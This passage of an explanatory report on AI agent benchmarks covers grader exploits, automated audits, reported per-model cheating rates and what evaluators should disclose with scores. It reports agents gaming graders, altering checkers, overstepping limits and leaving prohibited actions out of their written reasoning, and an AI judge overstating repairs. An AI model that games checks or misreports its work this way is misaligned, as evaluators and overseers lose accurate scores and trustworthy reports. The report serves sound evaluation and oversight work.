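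In the slide deck example, the test lacks task validity if it is meant to measure GUI skill, because an agent can pass with the permitted script, although the grader's verdict is correct. The altered checker shows a lack of outcome validity, because the grader reports work that nobody did. Zhu and colleagues also found that TAU-bench, a test of simulated customer service, counted empty responses as successful. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

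A checklist depends on people who have time to inspect every task. Later audits hand much of the inspection to AI models, and Rajan summarises several of them:

- Hacker-Fixer loops use one agent to attack a task, another to repair it and a third to confirm that an honest solution still works. They found 323 exploitable tasks among 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%.
- ABA flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks.
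- TestJack examines finished runs. It writes extra tests for requirements that a passing solution may have missed, and keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it. It rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passes on five benchmarks.

The 16% and the 34.4% measure different things. An agent could pass an exploitable task without solving it properly, but most agents may still solve it as intended. Only an audit of actual passes, like TestJack's, shows how much to subtract from a score.

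Automated auditors also make mistakes in both directions. In Rajan's experiments, an attacker that couldn't see the reference fix often rediscovered it, and 31% of its successful "exploits" were the right answer. An audit that counted these as exploits would have reported sound tasks as broken. Repairs were even less reliable. Of the new tests that an AI model wrote to block exploits, 61.9% wrongly rejected the reference fix. An AI judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, he found that only one had been.

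Running the code exposed these errors, and designers of GUI benchmarks can test their checkers in a similar way. Before issuing a repaired slide task, they could run the checker on two correct decks, one made by a person through the menus and one made by a script, as well as an untouched deck and a deck without its speaker notes. If the instruction doesn't specify a method, the checker should accept the first two and reject the others.

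One round of repairs may not be enough. Terminal-Bench 2.1 corrected problems in about 30% of the previous version's tasks, but it fixed none of the faults that had allowed the four undeserved passes Rajan found on that earlier version.

### Why one correction can't fit every model

Estimating how much workarounds inflate a benchmark's scores and subtracting that amount from every model's score leaves the ranking unchanged, even if some models rely on workarounds far more than others.

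AI agents seem to differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for the three Gemini models differ widely even though they come from the same developer, so even a separate correction for each company would be badly wrong.

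Rates that far apart could easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent scores 70% and cheats in 62.8% of its runs, while another scores 65% and cheats in 0.8%. If every run with cheating passed, honest passes would make up 7.2% of the first agent's runs and 64.2% of the second's. If none of those runs passed, both scores would stand. The evaluator has to find out which passes involved cheating, because the cheating rate alone doesn't determine the ranking.

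Applying Gray Swan's percentages to OSWorld scores would also be a mistake, because they come from the company's own private scenarios and a model's rate can change a great deal from one benchmark to another. The percentages don't measure ordinary scripting either. Faisal says an agent cheats if it interferes with the scoring, meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or oversteps a limit on what it may do. A permitted script does none of these. GPT-6.2 Astra could have a cheating rate of 0.8% and still complete most of its spreadsheet tasks without using the GUI, so a score may need separate corrections for cheating and for bypassing the GUI.

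Evaluators also can't predict cheating from a model's general ability. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time in its cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend by capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

The tasks differ as much as the models. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. Rajan compared 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that models passed the exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that gap arises because some of the other tasks are almost impossible to pass by any method, so subtracting 28.6 points to correct for inflation would remove a lot of genuine success.

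### What to disclose with a score

Readers can decide for themselves how to treat workarounds if the evaluator publishes enough information. They need at least six items, which fit in a short table. The example continues the invented case of agent C and assumes that an audit found two grader exploits among the agent's scripted passes and that the evaluator then reran the 40 scripted tasks.

| Item | What to state | Example for agent C |
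|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything the agent could use, including internet access | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard, terminal; internet on |
| Rules | The exact wording in the prompt, and how the evaluator enforced it | Any method allowed except access to grading files; violations fail |
| Version | Benchmark release, number of tasks, harness and test date | Release 2.1, 100 tasks, standard harness, November 2026 |
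| Route shares | Attempts and passes by each route | GUI: 36 of 60; script: 38 of 40 |
| Audit method | Who or what read which runs, and how often they miss violations | AI judge read all runs; people checked every flag and 20 other runs |
| Scores before and after correction | The original score and each corrected one, with the treatment used | 74% recorded; 72% after failing two exploits; 54% by GUI after the rerun |

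The information about tools matters because evaluators can run the same benchmark under different settings without knowing it. CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had posted.

Rules should ban exactly what the evaluator means to ban. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt prohibited looking up further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. The new prompt allows the source code but prohibits published analyses and attack code. With clearer rules, CAISI's AI reviewers also raised fewer false alarms.

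The audit can't rely on asking the agent. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often took the prohibited action without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses an AI monitor that reads the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, and measures how many known cases the monitor misses. AISI still treats its rates as lower bounds, and other figures for detected cheating are best read the same way.

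Evaluators of GUI benchmarks leave out the route shares more often than any other item. Graders have to base these shares on what each action did rather than on tool names. Published trajectories let other people check the classification. If an evaluator can't release every trajectory because the tasks are private, CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset, or at least the test settings and the review method.
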